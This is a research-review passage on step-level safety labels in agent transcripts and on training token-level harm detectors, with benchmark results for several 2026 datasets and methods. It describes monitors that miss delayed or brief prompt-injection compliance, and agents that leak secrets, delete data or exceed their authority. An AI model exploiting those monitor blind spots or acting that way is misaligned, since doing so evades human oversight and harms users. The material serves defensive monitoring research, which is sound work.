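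Many safety datasets label whole transcripts but not individual steps. *ATBench* (2026), for example, gives each transcript a verdict and a type of risk. Three other datasets from 2026 have both an overall safety label and step labels.

| Dataset | Transcripts | Average steps | What the step labels mark | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINTBench | 596 | 24.0 | Risky steps by an agent that nobody attacked | Three people reviewed each synthetic transcript |
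| StepShield | 9,429 | 12.7 | The first step outside the agent's authority | Agreement on the step: κ = 0.82 |
| AgentDrift | 12,536 | 5.7 | Where a malicious instruction enters and which steps obey it | Manual audit of 1,200 transcripts |

The statistic κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Almost all of these transcripts are synthetic, so their creators usually knew where the fault was before anyone checked.

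In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes with serious consequences, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient, and excluded ordinary task failures. They made most of the risky transcripts by inserting one to three faults into safe ones. Three annotators voted on whether to accept each of 1,147 candidates, and the dataset kept only those that all three accepted, which probably made the remaining cases easier. Any two annotators agreed 81% of the time (κ = 0.54), but this figure measures agreement about whole transcripts, not how often people would independently mark the same step.

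Even so, language models did much worse at locating risky steps than at recognising risky transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average F1 of 80 for the overall verdict, but the best localisation F1 for any model was 61, against 90 for trained people. The localisation scoring was generous, because it accepted any prediction within three steps of a marked one, and a random guess in a 24-step transcript would land that close to a given step about 29% of the time. When models also had to identify which of five kinds of rule the agent had broken, the best F1 dropped to 46. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference. The tests used models available in spring 2026, so current ones may do better.

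Wang and colleagues also cut each unsafe transcript immediately after its first risky action and mixed the shortened transcripts with openings from safe ones. The best average F1 for telling them apart was 64, and most models tended to label transcripts "safe". This suggests that the models often detect a mistake from its later consequences, but a monitor needs to detect it before those consequences occur.

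In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that searched for 847 text patterns in transcripts of coding agents that, for example, copied secrets or deleted data. It raised an alarm on 86% of the bad transcripts, but more than three quarters of those alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% came at the first bad step or within the next three, about the same as the 24% expected from random timing. Despite its high detection rate, the monitor often responded to earlier, safe steps instead of the unsafe one, a similar error to that of the cost function that assigned blame only to the ramp.

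In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. They give separate labels to the step where the instruction enters the transcript and the steps where the agent obeys it. In some transcripts, the agent continues the user's task for a while after reading the instruction and obeys it later. A simple classifier based on surface features detected 88% of the attacks that took over the rest of the transcript, but only 23% of these delayed attacks. It detected 8% of attacks in which the agent obeyed for one or two steps and then returned to its task. Averaging evidence over a whole transcript would tend to hide such brief violations.

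In the same project, a language model used to check the labels misjudged harmless content that resembled an attack. Readable text makes labelling easier, but people still need to check a model's judgments.

### Training a detector on whole-reply labels

A detector that runs while a model is writing has to score every token or step, but most of its training labels cover complete replies. Copying the label to every token, as RLSF does with states, marks the harmless opening of a harmful reply as unsafe. Training only on the last token avoids this, but *Kelp* (2025) points out that it encourages late alarms and leaves the earlier scores uncontrolled. Kelp instead pushes the scores of the first few tokens towards "safe" and those of the last few towards the reply's label, and discourages drops in the score between them. This works if harmful replies start harmlessly, but it mislabels the opening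 of a reply that is harmful from the first sentence.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the detector's own scores to revise its training targets. In the first pass through the data, every token's target is its reply's label. After that, the method treats large rises in the detector's score within a harmful reply as likely starting points of the harm. Suppose the scores for four successive tokens are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. The rises are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, or 12.5%, 75% and 12.5% of the total rise. The running total of these shares gives new targets of 0, 0.125, 0.875 and 1. The method blends these targets with the original label, whose weight falls from 1 to 0 over the first four passes.

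In a controlled comparison, a detector trained throughout on copied labels raised 137 false alarms on safe replies, compared with 38 when it was trained with the revised targets. Missed harmful replies rose from 10 to 31, but the F1 for raising an alarm at any point in a harmful reply still improved from 87.7 to 93.6. This is direct evidence that copied labels cause over-penalisation in text, and that a detector can remove much of it without new labels.

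However, the method has no independent evidence about where the harm starts. If the score jumps at a harmless word that is common in harmful replies, the next targets will reinforce the mistake, and only safe replies containing the same word can correct it.

Another approach keeps the original labels and changes how much each token counts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on labels for chunks of text. With $s_t$ for a token's score before its conversion to a probability, $y$ for the chunk's label and $\ell$ for the ordinary classification loss, the loss for a chunk is

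$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,\ell(s_t, y), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\eta}}.$$

Like softmax-weighted pooling, this method uses softmax weights with temperature $\eta$, but it averages the token losses instead of computing one loss from the averaged scores. In a safe chunk, training acts mainly on the highest-scoring token, which is the most likely to cause a false alarm.

For example, an unsafe chunk might have 100 tokens, only one of which is harmful. A probe that correctly gives the harmful token a score of 4 and the others −4 has a loss of 0.15 with $\eta = 1$, compared with 3.98 if every token counted equally. But a probe that gives all 100 tokens a score of 4 has a loss of only 0.02, so training on unsafe chunks still slightly favours blaming every token, and training on safe chunks has to counteract this.

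The loss comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a system for blocking attempts to extract dangerous information from a chatbot. In the paper's tests, combining this loss with smoothing over neighbouring tokens worked better than training on the highest score so far.

Some researchers have tried to mark the harmful tokens automatically before training. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports two attempts. One marked tokens whose probability differed greatly between an uncensored model and a safety-trained one. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to make the reply harmless by deleting words, and marked the deleted ones. Manual inspection showed that neither was reliable enough, so the researchers settled for a simple rule based on parts of speech. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses features of a model's internal activity that tend to accompany harmful content. It marks a token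 as unsafe only if such a feature is active and the whole text is labelled unsafe. This prevents false marks in texts labelled safe, but harmless tokens in an unsafe text can still be marked.

Scores for whole replies don't show which of these methods best locates the harm. In Wei and colleagues' streaming test, a reply counts as unsafe if the detector raises an alarm at any point. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by guessing from the user's question which replies will be harmful and raising the alarm at their first word. Felicia and colleagues' timing measure would reveal this because it gives no credit for alarms before the first bad step. Applying it to token detectors would require replies in which people have marked where the harm begins.
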